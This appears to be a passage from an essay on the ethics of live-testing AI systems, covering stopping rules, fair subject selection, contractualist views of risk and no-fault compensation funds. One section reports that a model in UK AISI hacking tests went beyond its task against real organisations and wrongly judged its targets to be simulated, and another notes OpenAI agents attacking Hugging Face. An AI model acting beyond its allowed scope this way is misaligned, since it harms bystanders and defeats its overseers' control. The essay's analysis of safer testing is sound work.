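For the third, the company needs a way to notice harm to people who don't complain. Some harm is irreversible, but a ban on any test that might contribute to a death would rule out most research on suicide safeguards. When a test carries such a risk, the company should have good evidence that the new version is at least as safe as the current one, which is close to the standard of care that Millar and Heppner borrow from medicine.

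A stopping rule keeps people who want a test to succeed from letting it run too long. OpenAI's staff had misgivings about the April 2025 update, but they had no agreed limit that would have forced a decision. Suppose a test group normally sends ten complaints a day about upsetting answers, and the company commits to stopping the test if it receives 20 in a day. Chance alone would trigger a stop about once in 290 days. If the new version doubled the average number of complaints, the company would have about a 90% chance of stopping within three days.

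The last condition needs the most care when the people at risk can't refuse. A company can warn its users and let them leave, but it may not know who the bystanders are until it has harmed them. It therefore has to build their protection into the test, for example by blocking an agent's access to outside systems.

Consent isn't one of the five conditions because agreeing to a pointless test doesn't make it worthwhile. A company that meets all five should still tell people about the test and ask for their consent whenever it can.

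An untested launch should have to meet the same conditions. It would usually fail the second one, since a small staged release could provide the same information with less harm. An urgent repair can be an exception, because delaying it for a test may leave everyone exposed to a known danger.

### The ChatGPT router

OpenAI didn't need a live test to decide which model should answer messages about suicide, since clinicians' ratings clearly favoured the newer one. The uncertainty was about people with milder troubles, such as a breakup. OpenAI could have learned a good deal about them by running the router in shadow mode and having clinicians compare both models' answers to old messages. It may have done some of this privately.

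Neither method would have shown whether a sudden change of tone made a grieving person give up on the conversation, which was a good reason for a small live test. If 20% of people normally stopped writing after such an answer, OpenAI would have needed about 26,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 21%. Together, the two groups would have been about one in 15,000 of its users.

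The unlabelled switches also made harm harder to detect, because users who received a worse answer couldn't tell OpenAI that the router was the cause. A switch was easy to undo, but the effect of a bad answer on a distressed person was not. OpenAI had announced no stopping rule, but few bystanders were at risk.

Judging by what OpenAI made public, the router as introduced failed the second condition and probably the third and fourth. A labelled test could have met all five if it had followed a shadow run, involved a small group of users with milder troubles, and had a published stopping rule.

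### Internet access in hacking tests

The UK's AISI left internet access on when it tested how well seven AI models could hack, because it wanted to match what a capable human attacker could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs Claude Mythos 5 took actions that were outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

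A realistic test can change an important decision. If a model seems harmless only because it can't look things up, its developer may release it with weak safeguards. But a tester should try the model offline first. If it can carry out a dangerous attack offline, it needs strong safeguards regardless of what it could do online.

If the offline result leaves doubt, the tester can move to copies of websites or read-only access. Judging by OpenAI's simulated tools, such substitutes can be convincing, but ordinary coding work is probably easier to imitate than the whole internet, especially when the model is trying to break into things. A test with an open connection may therefore show something that no substitute can.

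However, connecting a model to real people exposes them to harm and adds less realism than it seems to, because the model may still treat them as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated AISI's test in a simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 took the year 2026 on real systems' clocks as proof that the scene was staged.

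Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model believes nothing is real. If testers follow this advice, they can learn more from offline tests, which weakens the case for live ones.

An open connection also makes harm hard to detect and reverse. Victims may not notice an intrusion, as Anthropic's incidents showed, and nobody can recall a harmful package once strangers' computers have run it. Under a strict stopping rule, AISI would have done the runs one at a time and halted the first time Mythos 5 went beyond its task. The model did so in about one run in five, so AISI would on average have stopped after about five runs, with one incident instead of nine.

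AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how AISI designs its tests. On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing. Its hacking tests no longer have open internet access by default.

A test that puts a model on the open internet with its filters off and tells it to break into something fails the fifth condition, because the tester can't list everyone the model might attack, let alone ask their permission. A test with read-only access to an approved list of sites could pass if someone watches each run and can cut the connection. With these limits, the tester might underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model, but can allow for that by requiring stronger safeguards than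 the result alone would justify.

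## Sharing the burden fairly and paying those harmed

A live test can be worth its risk and still be unfair if the people exposed gain nothing from it or have to pay for their own injuries. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Exposed | Agreed | Stood to gain | Received money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's emotion experiment | 689,003 users | Nobody, beyond the terms of service | Facebook, the researchers, perhaps later users | Nobody |
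| ChatGPT's safety router | Users whose messages triggered it | Nobody, beyond the terms of service | Users in distress, OpenAI | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has announced |
| Fable 5's biology filter | People with harmless biology questions | Nobody, though Anthropic gave notice | The public, users in other fields, Anthropic | Nobody, and some paid for blocked requests |
| AI accounts on Reddit | Members and moderators of r/changemyview | Nobody | The researchers, perhaps other forums | Nobody |
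| Flawed Linux patches | Kernel maintainers | Nobody | The researchers, perhaps Linux users | Some maintainers, as wages from their employers |
| OpenAI's hacking tests | Hugging Face and other organisations | Nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI, perhaps the public | Nobody, as far as the companies have announced |
| Uber's test car | Everyone on the road | Uber's employee | Uber | Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter |
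| Cruise's driverless taxis | Passengers and everyone on the road | Passengers | Cruise, passengers | The injured pedestrian |
| Hawthorn Center drill | Children, staff and police | None of the patients and few of the staff | Hardly anyone | 50 children and 90 staff |
| PolyHeme trial | 714 badly injured patients | Few, though residents could opt out | Future patients, Northfield, some participants | Nobody had a right to payment under the emergency rule |

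The three known payments from testers followed a death, a severe injury and a drill that led to lawsuits. People who lost hours of work, such as Reddit's moderators, got nothing from the testers. Apart from paid staff, Cruise's passengers were the only group that clearly agreed to the testing and stood to gain from it. The pedestrian whom a Cruise taxi dragged was not a passenger.

### Choosing whom to expose

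Medical researchers face a similar problem when they recruit people for a trial. MacKay and Saylor, in *Four Faces of Fair Subject Selection*, divide fairness in recruitment into four requirements:

- Fair inclusion: the study includes enough different kinds of people for its results to benefit all of them.
- Fair burden sharing: if taking part is likely to leave people worse off, the burden goes to those best able to bear it, and nobody faces an unacceptably high risk.
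- Fair opportunity: if taking part is likely to leave people better off, everyone suitable has a fair chance to join.
- Fair distribution of third-party risks: researchers choose participants in a way that doesn't put unfair risks on bystanders.

Whether a company should worry more about sharing burdens or opportunities fairly depends on whether the safeguard helps the user. A weapons filter doesn't, so the company should spread the annoyance widely and spare people who need a quick answer, such as a nurse checking a dose. A crisis safeguard probably does, so the company should be more concerned about whom it leaves out. If more people want to join than the test can take, the company could hold a lottery or favour those likely to benefit most. MacKay's *Fair Subject Selection in Clinical and Social Scientific Research* discusses both, among other options.

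The four requirements can conflict. Researchers have often kept pregnant women out of trials to protect them, which has left doctors with little evidence about which treatments are safe in pregnancy. A chatbot company that excluded everyone with a history of depression from its safety tests would make the same mistake. MacKay and Saylor usually put inclusion first, unless the risk to participants or bystanders is unacceptably high, because the purpose of research is to produce knowledge that benefits people fairly.

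MacKay reports that other ethicists reject a fixed order. Owen Schaefer thinks the priorities should depend on the study, while Elise Smith and Charles Dupras think the risks are usually too uncertain for a ranking to help an ethics board. MacKay also warns that the order was designed for medical research on competent adults. The order fits a test of a suicide safeguard fairly well, since the result may protect people's health, but it doesn't justify exposing vulnerable people to risk in a test meant to sell more subscriptions.

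Volunteers are the obvious first choice because they have agreed to take part. If the company pays them, however, most of the risk may fall on poor people who need the money, even though everyone consented. Another common choice is the developer's own staff, as at GitLab. Employees understand the product and share in its success, but they may find it hard to refuse, as did the Hawthorn employee who feared losing his job. They also can't stand in for teenagers or people in crisis.

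Testing a safeguard on people who stand to benefit from it at least means that those who bear the risk could also gain. This works for a crisis safeguard but not for a weapons filter. For a weapons filter, choosing users at random is fairer than choosing free users or people in a country with weak regulators.

Random selection can still burden some people much more than others if a company runs many tests. Suppose it runs 100 tests a year and randomly picks a new 1% of users for each. The average user is in one test, but about 37% of users are in none and almost 2% are in four or more. With 800 million users, that is about 15 million people in at least four tests. The company could avoid this by recording who has been in a recent test and leaving them out of the next ones. It should also avoid picking people by the same digits of their account numbers each time, which would put the same 1%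 in every test.

It would be sensible to test first on staff and volunteers to find the obvious faults, then on a random sample of users who have agreed, with enough vulnerable people included to show whether the product is safe for them. Those people need closer monitoring than everyone else, and the company should leave out anyone for whom the danger is too high.

### Judging the risk beforehand or the harm afterwards

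A lottery seems fair because everyone has the same chance of being picked. Philosophers disagree about whether an equal chance is enough to justify the harm that follows. Much of the argument takes place within T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an action is right only if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject.

Under contractualism, people can object only on their own behalf, so small gains to many people can't be added together to outweigh a terrible loss to one. It would be wrong to kill a man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because his complaint is far stronger than any one of theirs. But most real decisions involve a risk of death rather than a certain victim, and contractualists disagree about how to count that risk.

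Johann Frick defends ex ante contractualism, which judges a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

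If a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0, then the first vaccine gives each child 8 for certain, and the second gives each child an average of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone choosing for a single child would pick the second. Frick argues that the same choice is right for all million children, because we could tell each of them that we had done what was best for them given what we knew.

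But about 1,000 children would die. Ex post contractualists judge the policy by what people will actually suffer, even if nobody yet knows who will suffer it. They would choose the first vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg.

Rüger objects that Frick's view gives too much weight to ignorance. In one of his examples, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants would survive but be disfigured and left with lives worth 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, under contractualism you should save her.

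Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. The fatal shot gives each an average prospect of 9.62, compared with 9.52 if the villain shoots at the other boxes. On Frick's view, the fatal shot is now preferable. Rüger finds this hard to accept, because the person in the ordinary box will still die.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes an alternative that discounts a complaint only for objective chance, not for ignorance. On that view, a company presumably couldn't treat a harm as less serious just because it hadn't found out which users were vulnerable.

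The ex post view has a different weakness. If a policy exposes enough people to a tiny risk, somebody will almost certainly suffer, and that person's complaint may be strong enough to forbid the policy. The view could therefore rule out air travel and much of ordinary life. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualist principles about risk tend either to become another way of adding up harms and benefits or, if applied to ordinary conduct, to forbid all action.

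### What the two views say about a random 1% test

Suppose again that a chatbot has 800 million users and its new version seriously injures one user in 100,000. Testing it on a random 1% of users would injure about 80 people, and launching it untested would injure about 8,000. Before the test group is drawn, each user's risk of serious injury is one in ten million with the test and one in 100,000 with the untested launch.

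Everyone therefore has better prospects with the test than with an untested launch, so Frick's view favours the test. It could also favour testing over keeping the old version, if each user's expected gain from a better chatbot is worth a one in ten million risk.

The ex post view starts with the complaints of the 80 people who will be injured. If the test is of a crisis safeguard that should prevent 200 equally serious injuries, those 200 people have equally strong complaints against not testing, and their greater number can justify the test. If the company is only testing faster replies, nobody who has to wait a little longer has a complaint comparable to a serious injury, so the test would be wrong unless the company could make good the harm. Both views would allow a test of a weapons filter whose worst effect is a blocked homework question.

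An equal chance of selection also doesn't mean an equal chance of injury. A flattering chatbot may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone prone to delusions. Under Frick's view, a company that doesn't know who is vulnerable can treat the harm as a small risk to everyone, which seems to reward it for not finding out. Frick partly answers this by accepting ignorance only within "justifiable limits" (quoted in Rüger) on what it is reasonable to spend finding out. A company that could identify the people most at risk with a few optional questions couldn't justify its ignorance this way.

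### Bystanders who gain nothing

A chatbot user may benefit from the finished product. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers someone who bears a risk from an activity that doesn't benefit him. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people in his position each have a one in a million chance of being hit by falling aircraft debris. Jeb is hit and loses an arm.

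Frick's view allows a tiny risk to someone like Jeb, because his small chance of injury matters less than the benefits passengers would lose if nobody could fly. But if the airlines can compensate people cheaply, Jeb could reasonably reject a rule that gives him no compensation, since compensation would improve his prospects and passengers could still fly. A tester who could afford to compensate bystanders but offers them nothing therefore fails to meet the standards of both views.

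The two views disagree about how to compensate people. Endörfer compares paying $500,000 to each person who is injured with paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. The expected value is the same, so someone who cares only about average prospects has no reason to prefer either. If the advance payment were a dollar, that person should prefer it. Endörfer calls it callous to tell Jeb that his dollar has settled the matter, and argues that only the ex post view explains why he is owed the larger sum.

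Frick's supporters could reply that people fear a large loss and would prefer the $500,000 guarantee. Endörfer answers that a slightly larger advance payment could offset that fear when the risk is tiny. Frick's supporters could also say that everyone has a duty to help an injured person. But if that duty covers only emergency treatment, Jeb still lacks his arm and his former income. If it covers everything he has lost, it also removes the ex post view's main objection to air travel.

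Endörfer is right that the larger payment is owed, and there is also a practical reason for it: only compensation after the harm can reliably reach victims who can't be identified in advance. Jeb could in theory spend his 50 cents on insurance, but nobody insures against a test they have never heard of. A company running a hacking test also doesn't know beforehand whose server its agents might enter. Hugging Face couldn't have been paid in advance because OpenAI didn't expect to attack it.

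### Pay, refunds and compensation

A company that wants to treat people fairly may owe them three kinds of payment. Participation pay compensates everyone who takes part for their time and trouble, whether or not anything goes wrong. A refund returns what a customer paid for a service they didn't get. Injury compensation makes up for harm and is owed to bystanders as well as participants. *Fair payment and just benefits to enhance diversity in clinical research* recommends considering injury costs separately from participation pay.

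The distinction between paying people to take part and compensating them for harm matters because a company could otherwise use a small payment to avoid a large one. Someone who accepts $10 to try a chatbot hasn't given up the right to compensation for a mental breakdown. A free month of premium features might be a reasonable reward for taking part, but it would be an insult to someone who ended up in hospital.

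Refunds are the easiest of the three to calculate. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and a test sends a tenth of their messages to a weaker model, the company could return $2. Refunding 300,000 subscribers this way would cost $600,000. Anthropic could refund established customers for blocked biology requests once it finds the requests were harmless. Free users don't pay, so the company could give them extra use of its better model instead.

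### The case for paying without proof of fault

No-fault compensation pays people injured by a test without requiring them to prove negligence. In *Just compensation*, Henry, Larkin and Pike (2015) propose it for medical research in the United States. They argue that people who accept the benefits of a shared enterprise should compensate those injured for its sake, as a country does when it supports wounded veterans. This duty doesn't depend on why a soldier enlisted or on whether a patient hoped an experimental drug would help.

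Injured participants in the United States can sue but seldom win. They have to show that the researchers failed in a duty, that someone was at fault and that the study caused the injury. Researchers who followed the official rules have a strong defence, and a patient who was already ill may be unable to show that the treatment made things worse. A study can also injure people when nobody has done anything wrong. Henry and colleagues would still let people sue if they preferred, since a court can punish misconduct.

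One proposal is for research institutions and sponsors to pay first, through insurance or their own reserves. They are the first to profit from research, can reach injured people quickly, and can pass some of the cost on to society through higher prices. Having to pay would also make them reconsider their riskiest studies. These reasons all apply to AI companies. The argument for paying bystanders is even stronger, because they never chose to take a risk for anyone else's benefit.

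### Research injuries in the United States and Europe

Because the Common Rule doesn't require anyone to compensate injured participants, American institutions set their own policies. Henry and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of research institutions offered neither free medical care nor other compensation, and fewer than 5% promised to pay unconditionally. The University of Washington, by contrast, offers injured healthy volunteers up to $250,000 of treatment at its own facilities and up to $10,000 for other expenses. According to *Research Participant Bill of Rights*, there is little evidence that American practice has changed much since 2012.

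*A python's embrace?* (Winters, 2026) explains that Article 76 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires each member state to have a system for compensating people injured in drug trials, through insurance, a guarantee or something equivalent. The details depend on national law. The AI Act doesn't give this protection to someone injured in a real-world test of hiring software.

Insurance can itself become an obstacle to testing. Winters studied COPCOV, a trial sponsored by the University of Oxford that enrolled 4,652 people in 11 countries to test whether malaria drugs could prevent COVID-19. Additional insurance cost more than £110,000, or about £24 per participant, and delayed approval by up to nine months in some countries. An AI company that had to buy a new policy for each small test might be tempted to launch without testing. A standing fund that covered all its tests would avoid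 most of the delay.

### A levy on every vaccine dose

The United States already has a no-fault fund for people injured by vaccines, which Congress created in 1986 partly to keep vaccines available and their prices stable. *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025) explains that the government pays for it by collecting 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. The levy is therefore 75 cents on a flu vaccine and $2.25 on a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, according to HRSA, the federal agency that administers the programme.

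The fund pays for medical expenses, lost wages and reasonable legal fees. It also pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. At the end of November 2025 it held about $4.7 billion.

The programme also makes it easier to prove what caused an injury. An official table lists conditions linked to each vaccine and how soon their symptoms should appear. If someone's illness matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is proof of another cause. Anyone whose illness isn't listed has to prove the connection.

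Even so, a claim generally takes two to three years, and people filed 1,300 in the 2025 fiscal year. Henry and colleagues note complaints that the process has become too adversarial. In July 2026 members of Congress proposed raising the levy to $2.20 and asking for estimates of what it would take to reduce the backlog, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills.

AI companies could copy the vaccine levy more easily than the table of vaccine injuries. Doctors have studied vaccine reactions for decades, but nobody has a comparable list of harms caused by chatbots. A first table for AI could cover harms that leave clear records, such as deleted files, exposed personal data or a safeguard that failed to show a crisis line. An independent panel could add other harms as the evidence improves.

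### Objections to paying people

An offer of money is an undue inducement when it is so attractive that people ignore the risks or hide something that should exclude them. Offering $10 to try a chatbot probably won't have this effect, but $5,000 might persuade someone to hide a history of self-harm. This is a good reason to base pay for participation on time and effort rather than risk. It is a weak objection to compensating people for injuries, because compensation at best restores what they lost.

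Causation is harder to deal with, especially for mental illness. Suppose a company gives two versions of a chatbot to equally large random groups. In the group with the new version, 840 people have a breakdown, compared with 700 in the other. The new version probably caused about 140 of the 840 cases, but nobody can tell which. Each of the 840 people has only a one in six chance of being one of the 140, so a court that asked whether the new version more likely than not caused a person's breakdown might award nothing to anyone.

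The company could pay all 840 people $500,000 each, but most of the $420 million would go to people who would have become ill anyway. If it instead paid each person a sixth as much, about $83,000, the total would be $70 million, the same as full compensation for 140 people. The company would then pay for roughly the harm it had done, and the people the chatbot harmed would get something, though much less than they had lost. It would be better still to offer all 840 treatment immediately, because people in a crisis shouldn't have to wait for a statistical argument to be settled.

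Some people will make false claims. If 1% of 300,000 testers falsely claimed $500,000 each and the fund paid them all, it would lose $1.5 billion. The fund could pay small claims quickly and ask for medical evidence before paying large ones. The company's records could confirm which version a person had used and when. But the company would have a reason to reject claims, so an independent administrator should decide them. The administrator should see private conversations only with the claimant's permission.

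The most serious objection is that a rich company could treat compensation as a way of buying permission to hurt people. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets anyone point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger, and pay for the injury. The rule would be wrong even if every victim recovered completely, because it allows people to treat others with contempt. Compensation would become what the philosopher Peter Railton, quoted by Endörfer, calls "a toll one must pay in order to get on with it".

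A company should have to justify a test before anyone discusses compensation. The fund should publish the number of injuries from each company's tests, so that a company can't pay for the same mistake every year without the public knowing.

### Who should pay $1.5 million

If a company tests a new chatbot on 300,000 people to look for a harm that affects one user in 100,000, it should expect about three injuries. Compensation at $500,000 each would cost $1.5 million, half of the $3 million it would cost to pay every user $10 for taking part.

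| Who pays | Cost | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The 300,000 tested users | $5 each | The people who took the risk also pay for it |
| 100 million customers | 1.5 cents each | The company has less reason to prevent injuries |
| The company | $1.5 million | It may test less and launch more versions untested |
| The public, through taxes | Less than a cent each in a country of 300 million | Taxpayers subsidise a private product |

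The number of injuries will vary by chance, so the fund needs a reserve. If three injuries are expected, the chance of six or fewer is about 97%. A reserve of $3 million, or 3 cents per customer, would therefore be enough for most tests of this size.

Charging the tested users would be the least fair option, since they take a risk for everyone who uses the product later. Spreading the cost over all customers through a levy on companies is fairer and costs each customer almost nothing. But if every company paid the same levy, customers of careful companies would bear much of the cost of careless companies' mistakes. The levy should be higher for companies whose products injure more people, just as car insurance premiums are higher for drivers who crash often.

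The developer should pay the first part of every claim from its own money, so that it saves money by preventing injuries. The shared fund could cover the rest, and would also compensate people injured by a small developer that has gone bankrupt. Public money makes more sense for a test that mainly protects the public, such as one that shows whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Even then, the developer should pay for damage caused by its own carelessness.

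The fund has to cover harm from untested launches as well as from tests, or companies would have an incentive to skip testing. A levy on all customers suits this rule because the company pays it whether or not it tests. Bystanders should be able to claim without having paid anything.

### What money can't repair

No payment to Elaine Herzberg's family could compensate Herzberg herself. Endörfer treats death as a harm that can't be compensated, so under the ex post view a fund can't justify a test that is expected to kill someone. The test would have to prevent more deaths, or harms just as serious. He compares this to letting ambulances break traffic rules. Society can accept that a speeding ambulance may occasionally kill someone if speeding saves more lives than it takes, but an ambulance shouldn't run a red light to deliver cold medicine.

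The same reasoning could justify a careful test of a suicide safeguard even if someone in the test might die, but not a similar risk taken to make a chatbot more entertaining, however generous the compensation.

Money alone can't repair other losses. The Hawthorn settlement could pay for the children's therapy, but it couldn't make a loudspeaker announcement sound safe to them again. A company that has exposed someone's private messages can't make the people who read them forget, but besides paying the victim, it can delete its own copies, tell the victim who saw the messages, and help limit further damage.

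When a test harms a whole community, paying individual members may leave most of the loss uncompensated. The University of Zurich could have paid r/changemyview's moderators for the weeks they spent dealing with the experiment, but members would still have had reason to doubt strangers who described painful experiences. The university could have offered to fund tools for detecting AI accounts, chosen by the moderators, much as Hugging Face asked OpenAI to support defences that other organisations could use. It could also have let the forum decide whether any repair was acceptable, which would at least have given members a say they didn't have in the experiment.
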